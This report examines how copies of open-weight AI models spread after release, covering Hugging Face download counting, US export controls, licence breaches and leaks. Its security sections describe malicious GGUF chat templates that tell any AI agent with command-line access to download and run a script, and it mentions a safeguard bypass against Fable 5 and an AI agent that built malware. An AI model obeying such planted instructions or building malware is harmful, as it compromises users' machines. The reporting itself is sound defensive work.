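# Tracking Copies of Open-Weight AI Models After Release: Downloads, Geography and Acquisition by States

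## Open-weight models and what makes a copy unauthorised

An open-weight AI model is a trained model that its developer has put on the internet for anyone to download and run on their own machines. Other developers keep their models on their own servers and sell access to them. Several companies, many of them Chinese, now give strong models away, and each download makes a copy that the developer cannot see, change or take back. Researchers and governments want to know how many copies exist, which countries they are in, and whether armies or intelligence services hold any. They have only indirect evidence, from download counters on hosting sites, re-uploaded files, models built from other models, scans of the internet and records of use.

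### Weights, hubs and derivatives

A language model turns text into numbers, runs a long calculation on them, and turns the result back into text. The calculation also uses a fixed set of numbers called weights, and nearly everything the model can do depends on them. Developers set the weights through training, in which a program runs the model on an enormous number of examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to what the developer wants. Training is expensive, but copying the weights costs no more than copying any other large file. Anyone who has the weights and knows the model's architecture (the layout of the calculation) has the whole working model.

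GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI published in June 2026 under its trading name Z.ai, gives an idea of the scale. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, puts it at 753 billion weights and 1.51 terabytes, while the download page of Zhipu AI's *GLM-5* gives 744 billion. Willison's two figures fit together. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight,

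753 × 10⁹ weights × 2 bytes ≈ 1.51 × 10¹² bytes,

so the download consists almost entirely of the list of weights. It fits on one external hard disk. Running it at a useful speed takes a server with several high-end accelerator chips, so a person can perfectly well own a copy that they have no means of running.

Zhipu AI offers its model files on two hubs, the American site Hugging Face and China's ModelScope. A hub stores the files, shows a page with the model's description and licence, and counts download requests. Developers can also release a model without a hub. The French company Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a protocol in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another, so there is no central server to shut down. Models released in any of these ways are called "open-weight", whatever their licence. The term is weaker than "open source" because the training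 data and training code may remain secret.

People who have the weights can also alter them. A 2024 report on open models by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications and information policy, describes the usual methods. Users can fine-tune a model by training it further on new data, such as text in a language poorly covered in the original data. They can also merge several models into one or prune weights from a model, neither of which requires new data. Making these derivatives takes far less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards, and whoever does this can then share the altered version.

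Quantisation, which means storing each weight with fewer digits, makes copies much harder to count. Zhipu AI's *GLM-5.2-FP8* is an 8-bit version of GLM-5.2. At one byte per weight, it should take up roughly 0.75 terabytes, about half the space of the 16-bit version. Its answers are largely the same, but its files are different, so a program that looked for exact matches with the 16-bit files would find none.

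### Why a developer can switch off one kind of model and not the other

Users reach a hosted model through a website or an API (an interface for software), and the developer's servers run the model and send back only the answer. Most of the strongest American models work this way. According to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, the weights of such models typically stay on servers inside the United States, and only access to them crosses a border.

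In June 2026 a US government order led the American developer Anthropic to quickly shut off such access. On 9 June Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one underlying model. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. The government's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter ordered the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everybody. Fortune (2026) reported the shutdown within hours.

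According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. The letter had been prompted by Amazon researchers' discovery of a way of phrasing requests that got past Fable 5's safeguards. Before the model returned, Anthropic trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Every user then got the new filter and could not go back to a version without it.

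Z.ai introduced GLM-5.2 in the same week. On 13 June, the day after the directive, only subscribers to Z.ai's paid coding plan got access, so the model was still only hosted. Z.ai released the weights on 16 June, according to both Willison and Park (2026), in *Zhipu Doubles Down on Open Access as Beijing Considers Closing the Door*. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, date the download release to 13 June and describe it as the market's reply to Washington. Park also considers the timing deliberate. Z.ai may have chosen the date and the slogan in response to the directive (the model's page advertises "no regional limits, technical access without borders"), but training a model of this size takes longer than four days.

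If Zhipu AI had decided to withdraw the model on 17 June, it could have deleted the files from both hubs, but other companies could have kept serving it. That day Willison tried the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hosting companies, and counted nine providers there, one of which may have been Z.ai itself. The others could have continued to run the model on their own machines, as could anyone who had saved the files. A corrected version with better safeguards would have reached only the people who chose to install it. The NTIA says that developers who publish weights "cannot rescind access to the weights" and cannot moderate what people do with them. Removing the files from a hub does little to limit access, because people who have copies can share them by other routes.

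The same report makes two qualifications that people often omit when they repeat this. First, a release can be irreversible without being widespread. GitHub, the code-hosting company, told the NTIA that anything posted online is obscure by default, and that a model becomes widely available only if people discover it and platforms spread it. Second, the law can reach large models more easily than small ones. A large or heavily used model will probably run in a commercial data centre, whose owner has an address and can receive a takedown request, while a small model on a laptop has no such owner to contact.

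### Four grounds for calling a copy unauthorised

The term "unauthorised copy" has no obvious meaning for a model that anyone may download. People use it for at least four situations, which differ in whose authority the copy violates.

1. Breach of licence. The developer published the weights on certain terms, and the holder uses the copy or passes it on outside them. The terms range from almost nothing to bans on particular users and purposes. The NTIA observes that such restrictions can be hard to enforce.
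2. Leak. The developer kept the weights private or gave them to selected people, and somebody let them out, as happened with Meta's LLaMA in 2023.
3. Copying after a withdrawal. The developer published the weights and then took them down, and people went on copying them from other sources, as they did with Microsoft's WizardLM 2 in 2024.
4. Breach of law. A statute, an export control or a court order forbids someone to hold or transfer the weights, whatever the developer would have allowed.

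An unauthorised copy is one that somebody holds, passes on or uses against the developer's terms, after a leak, after the model has been withdrawn, or in breach of the law. One copy can meet several of these conditions. For example, if a sanctioned company runs a leaked model commercially, it may also be breaching both the developer's terms and the law.

Withdrawal is the weakest of the four. Taking files off a hub does not by itself cancel permissions the developer has already given. If the licence was permissive and had no provision for revoking it, a person who copies the files from a mirror the following week acts against the developer's present wishes but quite possibly within their own rights. Such copies are worth counting, since they show how little a withdrawal achieves. But anyone who reports them as "unauthorised" should explain what they mean by the term, because a lawyer would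 often disagree.

### Hard cases

Some licences bar military use. If an army laboratory downloads such a model anyway, as researchers with links to China's military did with Meta's Llama, its copy is identical to a university's. The weights don't record who holds them or why. A copy can also become unauthorised without being changed or downloaded again. For example, the laboratory might first use it for a civilian translation project that the licence permits, then build it into a targeting system. Authorisation therefore depends on who holds the copy and how they use it, which no inspection of the file can settle. The scope of the prohibition is also not always clear. Two competent lawyers could disagree about whether a triage assistant in a military hospital counts as military use.

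A copy that somebody made lawfully before a developer withdrew a model is easier to classify but just as hard to detect. The withdrawal does not apply retroactively, so keeping the copy is not unauthorised unless the original terms let the developer revoke permission. If the owner now uploads it to another site, each download from there counts as a copy made after the withdrawal. The old and new copies are identical, so an observer could tell them apart only by knowing when each was made, which is seldom recorded with the file.

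GLM-5.2 presents the opposite difficulty, because its licence permits almost every copy. Zhipu AI (2026) published it under the MIT licence, which gives "any person obtaining a copy" free permission to do practically anything with it. The main condition is that further copies keep the copyright and permission notice. Somebody who strips the notice and re-uploads the model is in breach. A foreign intelligence service that downloads the model, keeps the notice and runs it in a sealed room is not, and has the same rights under the licence as a hobbyist. The model has not been leaked or withdrawn either, so only the law could make such a copy unauthorised. For models of this kind, the number of unauthorised copies will be close to zero, however many copies might worry a security agency. Conversely, a student with an old leaked model on a laptop holds an unauthorised copy that need not worry anyone.

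The last case concerns models derived from other models. Graylin and Rosenwasser mention that the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model in June 2026 that it had built on Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. An enthusiast might merge Rio's model with another, and a small firm might then quantise the result to fit on phones. The phone model would be three steps from Qwen, and perhaps none of its weights would match those in Alibaba's files. If the original had carried a restriction, such as one on commercial use, it would bind the firm only if the licence covered derivatives and everyone in the chain had passed the terms on. If the enthusiast had attached a looser licence by mistake, the firm could be in breach despite acting in good faith. If the original had been leaked, the firm's position would be worse, because nobody in the chain would have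 had any rights to pass on. It seems best to call the phone model a derivative of Qwen, count it separately from copies of Qwen, and call it unauthorised only where somebody can show that the original terms, or a law, extend that far.

### Published weights in US export law

In the United States, the most obvious laws that copying a model might breach are export controls, which require companies to get a licence to send certain goods, software and technology abroad. The Commerce Department keeps a list of controlled items, each with a classification number, and its Bureau of Industry and Security administers the system.

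In January 2025 the bureau published a rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which put model weights on that list for the first time, as entry 4E091. The entry covered the weights of certain advanced closed models, roughly those trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, nobody could export these weights to arms-embargoed countries, including China and Russia. Elsewhere, only companies headquartered in the most trusted countries could store them, and only in data centres that met strict security standards.

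Open-weight models were exempt. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that a closed model above the threshold was also exempt if it was less powerful than the most advanced open-weight model. Whenever a developer anywhere published a stronger open-weight model, the rule therefore stopped covering closed models that were weaker than it. According to Tech Policy Press, the reasoning was practical, because nobody can contain the distribution of a model once it is public and a licence requirement would therefore be ineffective. The exemption does not imply that the bureau considered published models harmless.

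An older provision, section 734.7 of the export regulations, supports the same conclusion by exempting software that has already spread widely. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* connects this exemption with the First Amendment's free-speech guarantee. It remains unclear whether weights are themselves speech. Vagle (2026) acknowledges this in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, but argues that any licensing scheme for weights should include free-speech protections.

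On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the January 2025 rule, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the department had taken none of the steps needed to repeal the rule, which was still legally in effect and still in the Code of Federal Regulations. Many accounts, including the Harvard essay, wrongly treat the 2025 announcement as the rescission. The rule's control on closed weights remained in American law for about eighteen months, although officials had instructions not to enforce it.

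Instead of that control, Commerce's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 used its power to inform a single company, confidentially, that it now needs a licence. The letter cited a section on military-intelligence uses in particular countries but restricted foreigners of every country. The Harvard essay doubts that this was lawful, and its reasons help clarify the position of open weights. Under the regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it, but only if the technology is actually released to that person. A Fable user sends questions and gets answers without ever seeing the weights, much like a customer of a cloud service, and the bureau has long treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The essay expects Commerce to reply that users can imitate a model by training another on its answers, which is known as distillation.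 It finds that reply unconvincing, because the fact that someone could laboriously reconstruct a model does not turn other kinds of access into a release.

According to the essay, handing over the weights themselves probably would be a release. Downloading an open model therefore looks far more like an export than chatting with a hosted one, but the published model is the one that benefits from the exception for widely disseminated software. No court has had to address that combination. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to have the directive set aside. It also warns that if Commerce now regards models as controlled technology, the precedent could extend well beyond one or two developers.

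On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the framework of January 2025, stating that it "has never been enforced". It did so in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mainly about chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the classification for model weights, 4E091, was also removed. The list now has no separate entry for weights, open or closed. Commerce can still write to individual companies, as it did to Anthropic. The new rule also tightens control over computing power by requiring exporters to get a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to supply large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters in China or other arms-embargoed countries.

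*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control once weights are public, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are a plausible chokepoint for running a model of GLM-5.2's size, but restricting them does not prevent anyone from copying it. A foreign ministry or army that downloads a published American model currently breaks no US control specific to weights. If its copy is unauthorised, that is usually because of the licence.

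### Who wants to count copies

Developers may want to track copies of their models because a large number of downloads is good advertising. Those who put restrictions in a licence would also like to know whether anyone follows them.

Researchers who study the risks of open models need to know how far a model has spread before they can say what its release changed. The NTIA focused its report on marginal risk, which is the risk that open weights add to the risk from closed models and older technologies. It admitted that the evidence was thin because studies look at models that have already been released, so harm may be proven only after the release that caused it.

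Security agencies care less about whether someone is authorised to have a model than about what they can do with it. When Anthropic examined the Amazon report that had alarmed the government, it found that several weaker models could spot the same software flaws. One was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model whose previous version, K2.6, was open-weight. If people already have copies of a model with the same capability, shutting down a hosted model removes only one source of it, and an agency would want to know who has those copies.

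Legislators are considering proposals to restrict open models, and the NTIA advised that restrictions work best on models that have not yet spread widely. Applying that advice requires knowing how widely a given model has spread, but the figures cited in the debate often measure something else. Graylin and Rosenwasser, arguing against export controls, write that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of the traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to roughly 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. This is a striking change, but it covers only what one company's customers choose to rent and leaves out use by organisations that download the same models and run them on their own hardware.

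## What a download count measures

Download counts are the usual evidence in arguments about how far a model has spread, because hubs display them publicly beside each model. Unlike traffic on a rental service such as OpenRouter, they concern the files themselves. But a hub counts requests that reach its servers, so estimating how many people downloaded a model, or how many copies still exist, requires several assumptions, some of which are badly wrong.

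### Which request adds one

Suppose a programmer runs a script that loads GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face with Transformers, the company's free software library. The script and Hugging Face's server exchange messages over HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to load web pages.

1. The library asks about config.json, a short text file that describes the model's architecture. It first sends a HEAD request, which returns details such as the file's version but not its contents, to find out whether the programmer's disk already holds the current version.
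2. If the disk does not, the library sends a GET request, and the server returns the file.
3. The library requests the weights. Developers split large models across many files, so this can take hundreds of requests.
4. The library assembles the weights in memory, and the model is ready to run.

According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site counts only requests for certain "query files". For most models the query file is config.json, and the servers add one for "every HTTP request to these files, including GET and HEAD". The company chose this rule so that downloading a model split into 200 files would not count as 200 downloads. Transferring the 1.5 terabytes of weights in step 3 therefore does not change GLM-5.2's count.

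Fetching the configuration file alone therefore counts as a download, as does a transfer that breaks off after the first gigabyte. If a script runs again when all the files are already on disk, the library fetches nothing, but its HEAD request still adds one to the count. Taken literally, the rule would even count a first fetch twice, once for the HEAD request and once for the GET.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) describes the rule more loosely, defining a download as "any HTTP request to the model file hosting endpoint". By that definition, fetching a model split into 200 pieces once would count as more than 200 downloads. The report's figures come from the same counter, so the wording does not affect its data, but it could mislead readers into thinking that large models gain downloads faster because they have more files.

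The rule has exceptions. GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers, packs the whole model into one file, so the hub counts every request for a GGUF file. Publishers often offer the same model at several levels of quantisation, and a user who copies a repository (a model's folder on the hub) with twenty GGUF versions adds twenty downloads to the count. Hugging Face expects most people to take only one. The count can also be too low. According to an answer in the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing*, a model with no recognised query file can stay at zero however many people download its weights. In an older thread, *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub?*, the user jodiak reported 11 downloads of a private model after only viewing its page. A reply explained that the demonstration on the page had loaded the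 model in the background.

Hugging Face uses a stricter rule for datasets. It counts everything that one internet address fetches from a dataset within five minutes as a single download, according to *Datasets Download Stats*. The figures it gives to model publishers are "not deduplicated by user", according to *Publisher Analytics*. Publishers on its most expensive plan can buy a log with one line per request, showing the type of request, the country, the software that sent it, and a scrambled form of the user's account or internet address. A publisher could use this log to separate version checks from real transfers and estimate how many different accounts and addresses were involved. Researchers cannot buy the log for somebody else's model.

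The public total can also go down. In June 2026, a user who recorded it daily found that all-time downloads of Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba, had fallen from 19.7 million to 18.0 million in five days, while those of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had fallen 10.4%. Hugging Face replied in the thread, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026), that this was a known issue the team was working on, but did not give a cause. Without an explanation, outsiders cannot tell whether the higher or the lower number was wrong.

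### Two attempts to clean the figures

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, had better data than the public counter, since four of them work at Hugging Face. They took weekly download records from the company's internal databases, covering June 2020 to August 2025, and counted at most one download of a model per user per day. A program that loads the same model every few minutes then adds one to the day's total instead of several hundred. They also dropped every model with fewer than 200 downloads, on the grounds that hardly anyone except its maker was using it. This removed more than a million of the hub's 1.88 million models but only 2.4% of the downloads, and left 851,000 models with 2.2 billion downloads. (Their introduction gives 1.7 billion for the hub's two million or more models, a larger set with a smaller total, and they do not explain the difference.)

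Even after this cleaning, models from before 2023 had suspiciously many downloads. Longpre and colleagues attribute this to outdated automatic software and give the example of OPT-125M, a small language model that Meta released in 2022. The developers of vLLM, a program for serving language models, run automatic tests as they change the code. The tests download OPT-125M because it is small, and the developers have no interest in its answers. A limit of one download per user per day only partly solves this, because automated tests often run on temporary cloud machines, and each new machine can look like a new user.

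For their rankings, they therefore added a one-year window, which counts a download only if the model was less than a year old when downloaded. This assumes that people who want a good model will have switched to a newer one within a year, while test scripts keep downloading the old one. The window is reasonable for measuring current popularity but less suitable for measuring how many copies exist, because a laboratory that downloads a three-year-old model still has a working copy.

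The records also leave out the whole download history of any model that was no longer public when the researchers collected the data. The study therefore cannot show how far a model such as WizardLM 2 had spread before Microsoft took it down. The researchers call download figures "at best proxies for real usage" and recommend them for broad trends and relative popularity.

Lambert and Brand ask a narrower question about whose language models other people build on. They track about 1,500 models released since ChatGPT that take in and produce text, excluding image generators and embedding models (which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can compare meanings). Hugging Face gave them the download history of six leading developers' models from November 2023 to 10 July 2025. Since early July 2025, their own program has recorded each model's public total every day, and they calculate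 monthly downloads from the difference between totals.

They removed outliers from the older data with a standard test based on the interquartile range, which is the difference between the value that a quarter of days fall below and the value that a quarter exceed. If a model had fewer than 10,000 downloads on a quarter of days and more than 14,000 on another quarter, the range would be 4,000. Their threshold is 2.5 times the range. In the usual form of the test, this is added to the upper value, so a day with more than 14,000 + 2.5 × 4,000 = 24,000 downloads would count as an outlier.

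They did not apply the test to the data from August 2025 onwards, so their series would exclude a burst of automated requests in 2024 but include the same burst in 2026. They report that cumulative downloads grew sixfold in a year, from 339 million in March 2025 to 2.04 billion in March 2026, but the first figure is filtered and the second is mostly unfiltered. Much of the growth is surely real, but the change in filtering exaggerates it by an unknown amount. The change also falls within weeks of the point when Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads, which is the report's best-known finding.

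Since small models always collect more downloads than large ones, Lambert and Brand also propose a score that compares like with like, the Relative Adoption Metric:

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

Here D is the number of downloads that model m has received t days after its release, and C₁₀ is the number that the tenth-ranked model in the same size class b had at the same age. Qwen3.5-4B had 2.4 million downloads after 30 days. The tenth-ranked model in its class had 500,000, so Qwen3.5-4B scored 4.8. GLM-5, the predecessor of GLM-5.2, had 4.4 million, less than twice as many, but scored 20.2 because very large models rarely come close to that number. The score corrects for size, but not for automated requests that favour one model over others in its class.

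### Why the totals and shares disagree

Longpre and colleagues count 2.2 billion downloads and Lambert and Brand count 2.04 billion, but these totals measure different things and are close only by coincidence. Longpre and colleagues cover 851,000 models over five years, while Lambert and Brand cover about 1,500 models over little more than two. Lambert and Brand reach a similar total with so few models because they count repeated requests by the same user. Their series also continues to March 2026, by which time the Qwen models alone were getting 153.6 million downloads a month.

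The two sources differ even more on developers' shares of downloads. In Longpre and colleagues' table for the year to August 2025, Qwen has 4.6% of downloads and DeepSeek has 9.6%. In Lambert and Brand's data, Qwen has 942 million downloads, about 46% of the 2.04 billion total and several times as many as DeepSeek. The sources cover different periods and also calculate shares differently. Longpre and colleagues divide by downloads of all kinds of model, including image generators, while Lambert and Brand divide by downloads of a selected list of language models. Longpre and colleagues also credit a repackaged model to whoever repackaged it by default, which gives one such group, lmstudio-community, 16.4% of their total. They offer an alternative calculation that credits the original developer.

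Counting each user once a day also changes the rankings. Qwen's most popular models are small enough to suit automated tests, while DeepSeek's are too large for most test machines. AI World, which publishes statistics on open models, similarly finds that large models such as DeepSeek-R1 rise in the rankings when repeated downloads are removed. For the same reasons, estimates of Chinese models' share of downloads range from 17.1% in Longpre and colleagues to 41% in a spring review by Hugging Face (2026) and about 56% in Lambert and Brand's regional totals.

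*The ATOM Report* also gives two different download totals. Its methods section gives "over 3 billion downloads" for the tracked models between November 2023 and March 2026, while its results section gives 2.04 billion by March 2026. The second figure is the sum for the report's three regions, China (1.15 billion), the United States (723 million) and Europe (163 million). Lambert and Brand do not explain the difference of roughly a billion. Some of those downloads may belong to developers outside these regions, and the outlier test may have removed others.

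An appendix to the report gives some support to the second explanation. It lists the ten most downloaded models in each of seven size classes on 23 May 2026, and those 70 models have about 2.35 billion downloads in total. If the 2.04 billion total had kept growing at February's rate of roughly 225 million a month, all 1,500 models together would have had about 2.6 billion by then. That would leave only about 250 million for the other 1,430, several of which must be nearly as popular as the ones on the list. The raw counts are therefore probably well above the filtered series, although this does not account for the full billion. A total quoted from the report is unclear unless the writer says which one it is.

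### Test machines and data centres

The most downloaded model on Hugging Face is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small embedding model, several years old, that search tools use to find passages with similar meanings. Few people outside software have heard of it. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the company's mid-year figures, the hub recorded 1.55 billion downloads of the model in the first seven months of 2026, or more than 100 for each of the 13 million users Hugging Face had in 2025.

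A separate snapshot, taken on 9 July 2026, makes the figure credible. *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* (Friedman, 2026) found 255.4 million downloads for the same model. If that is the hub's standard 30-day figure, seven such months would give 1.79 billion. One small model can thus collect in seven months about 70% as many raw downloads as Longpre and colleagues counted for the whole hub in five years. Only 5,156 users had liked it. Many of the requests probably come from programs that reload the model whenever they start. Real searches may well depend on those programs, so the model is in use, but its download count is almost unrelated to how many people have a copy.

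A few models account for a large share of downloads. In Friedman's sample of the 3,000 most downloaded models, the top ten had 24.8% of downloads and the top 100 had 53.4%. Hugging Face's spring review states that the 200 most downloaded models account for 49.6% of all downloads on the hub, but this seems to be a mistake. Longpre and colleagues give the same percentage for 2,875 models, which are all those that appeared in the weekly top 200 over five years. The review's four authors also worked on that study.

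The AI Wire reports that 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 downloads by August 2026. About 426,000 models had at least 200, half as many as Longpre and colleagues found a year earlier with a stricter counting method. Lifetime totals should only grow, so unless publishers deleted models on a huge scale, the company must have revised its counts or the two analyses must define a download differently. For a model with 150 downloads, the maker's own tests and web crawlers could account for most of the total.

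Very large models matter more to security agencies, and they make up a tiny part of the traffic. Models with over 100 billion weights received 1% of all-time downloads, according to The AI Wire. Even these counts need care. *Four weeks of open weights* (2026), a survey of new releases, lists 513,000 downloads for GLM-5.2 in its first month. If each had been a complete copy, the hub would have sent out

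513,000 × 1.51 terabytes ≈ 775,000 terabytes

of data for one model, to half a million people of whom very few have a machine that could run it. It is much easier to believe that most of these requests read the configuration file and stopped there, or came from machines that already had the weights.

Counts can also be far too low. Lambert and Brand point out that an organisation can download a model once to its own storage and never contact the hub again, and that cloud companies do the same for their customers. Counts for a model's main repository also leave out repackaged versions stored elsewhere. The same survey gives 1.14 million downloads for the main repository of Ornith-1.0-35B, a coding model from DeepReinforce, and another 1.79 million for a separate repository containing its GGUF version, so the main page shows less than half of the combined total. Other hubs, such as ModelScope,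 keep their own counts.

A hypothetical example shows how far a download count can exceed the number of lasting copies. A model has three users, and the hub counts one download each time one of them loads it. A software company tests its product 300 times a day on fresh machines, which adds 9,000 downloads in a 30-day month. A university group runs 33 jobs a day on its computing cluster, which adds 990. A hobbyist loads the model once on each of ten evenings, which adds 10. The hub reports 10,000 downloads, but there may be only two lasting copies at the end of the month, because the company's test machines delete their files after each run.

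Suppose a phone company downloads another model once, copies it to a thousand of its own servers and uses it to answer questions from a million customers. The hub reports one download, but the company has a thousand copies, and the million customers use the model without having a copy.

Longpre and colleagues' method would help with the first model. If the hub recognised the software company as one user, the count would fall from 10,000 downloads to 70, with 30 each for the company and the university and ten for the hobbyist. But if it counted every test machine as a new user, the total would stay above 9,000. The phone company's model would not appear in their data, because one download is below the minimum of 200. An organisation that wanted to hide its interest in a model could easily do as the phone company did, downloading the files once and carrying them to a network with no internet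 connection.

### What usage data can confirm

Lambert and Brand acknowledge most of these problems, including that bots and automated tests inflate counts, particularly for small models, and that counts leave out private deployments. They reply that "all available usage data is strongly correlated" with downloads and shows the same trends. If the counts were mostly noise, independent measurements should not agree with them.

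Derivatives provide the best evidence that download shares reflect real use. Making a derivative takes some work, and a test script that loads a model and then discards it doesn't produce one. In Lambert and Brand's data for February 2026, Qwen models were the basis of 69% of new derivatives, and Qwen had about 68% of downloads among the nine largest developers. The two figures don't cover quite the same group of models, and derivative counts are also noisy. For example, Lambert and Brand attribute a jump in Qwen's share of derivatives in June 2024 mostly to spam.

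Data from OpenRouter, their other main source, match the download counts by country but much less by developer. In January 2026, DeepSeek's models processed 31.1% of the text that open models handled on OpenRouter, and those of the Chinese company Xiaomi processed 27.2%. All Chinese developers together had 72.7%, which left no more than about 14% for Qwen, the leader by far in downloads. Xiaomi had reached its share within weeks of releasing a model that had very few downloads. Meta's Llama models had fallen to zero on OpenRouter by August 2025 but still had the second-highest download total.

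Lambert and Brand do not publish a correlation coefficient, and their OpenRouter data include only each month's ten most used models, so some of these gaps could be smaller in the full data. Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter because they considered its customers and selection of models too limited and thought it favoured models that people cannot easily rent elsewhere.

The reply justifies using downloads to track trends, but not to estimate the number of people or copies. If Qwen's downloads grow much faster than Llama's for a year, and developers also switch to Qwen for their derivatives, then people are probably turning to Qwen. But if every model's count were 50 times too high, the trends, shares and correlations with other data would all be the same. OpenRouter's traffic also doesn't include copies on private machines.

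### From 2,428 downloads to victims

For a November 2026 security report, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five models containing hidden malware, with 2,428 downloads between them. The report's title, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, treats each download as a victim. However, the text notes that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, and concludes that the number of affected users must be "lower or equal".

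The traps used the chat template, a small program inside the model's file that formats each conversation before the model reads it. An account called Mir2k had uploaded two models with a Windows trojan hidden at the end of the file, in a part that the software for running models does not read. On 26 November it changed their templates so that the models would begin every answer with a command to unpack and start the trojan. The other three models came from an account called timdedid. When a user's message contained "What is", their template added an instruction for any AI agent with access to the computer's command line to download and run a script.

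ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) breaks down the total. The two Mir2k models had 1,488 and 458 downloads, and the other three had 482 together. To become a victim, a person had to pass through several stages that the counter does not record:

- They had to receive the file. The hub counts HEAD requests for GGUF files too, so security scanners and crawlers that merely checked the file would also be in the 2,428. Düzgün's own scan took place the day before he read off the total and may have added to it.
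- For the Mir2k models, they needed the version with the altered template. Anyone who had downloaded the file before 26 November had the trojan on their disk but no command to start it. Düzgün took the count on 27 November, so the dangerous version had been available for at most two days.
- They then had to do something more. A Mir2k user had to copy a strange command from the model's answer and run it on a Windows computer. A timdedid user had to have given an agent permission to run commands.

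Nobody has published how many people got through all of these stages. The number could be zero. It could also exceed the download count, because one person can download a file and pass it to ten colleagues. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found an identical copy of one of the timdedid files on Ollama, another site for downloading models, with 173 downloads not included in the 2,428. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but this did not remove files people had already downloaded.

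Attackers also have a reason to inflate the count, since a popular model looks trustworthy. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer discovered malicious code in a repository that imitated an OpenAI release. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports over 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed the repository. The Hacker News (2026) reported about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours, and a suspicion that somebody had inflated both counts. If the suspicion is right, most of those downloads were part of the attack, and there were far fewer than 244,000 victims.

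Evidence from the malware itself is much better when investigators can get it. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a separate case from November 2026, in which the security company JFrog examined a fake Llama model that stole passwords and keys and sent them back through Hugging Face. JFrog was able to inspect the stolen data and found nothing from a real victim. The only secrets there came from the machine that had built the malware, which had infected itself 14 seconds after the upload.

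## Mirrors, re-uploads and torrents after a withdrawal

When a publisher deletes a model from a hub, its page and download counter disappear. Tracking the model's spread after that means looking for other people's copies. Some have public pages with their own counters, while others leave almost no trace.

### Where the copies go

A mirror is a copy of a model's files hosted by someone other than the original publisher. It usually keeps the model's name, so an observer can find it by searching and read its download count. Mirrors are easy to make. Pinokio offers a small app, Hugging Mirror, that copies a repository into the user's own Hugging Face account once they paste in its address. Pinokio advertises the app by pointing out that publishers sometimes change their minds and take models down.

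Other people re-upload a model under a new name, often to hide it from moderators. The new page also has a download counter, but a search for the old name won't find it, so an observer has to recognise the model by its files.

A private cache is a copy that an organisation keeps on its own storage, like the phone company's in the earlier example. Outsiders see at most the one download that created it.

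With a torrent, users' computers send the files directly to one another through BitTorrent. There may be no download page or counter, but the computers have to find one another, so an observer can count those connected at a given moment.

A few developers mark the descriptions of their models so that they can trace re-uploads. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026), a study of image models made for purposes that the major hubs prohibit or restrict, found that four developers had pasted 107 politically sensitive Chinese phrases into the descriptions of 12 models. If somebody copies the description along with the model, a web search for the phrases will find the copy. A strictly moderated site may also delete the copy because of the phrases.

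### LLaMA, WizardLM 2 and VibeVoice

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a set of four language models, to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, a torrent link to the whole package appeared about a week later on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and users soon uploaded the models to GitHub and Hugging Face. The four models have 118 billion weights in total. At two bytes per weight, they take up about 236 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop's disk.

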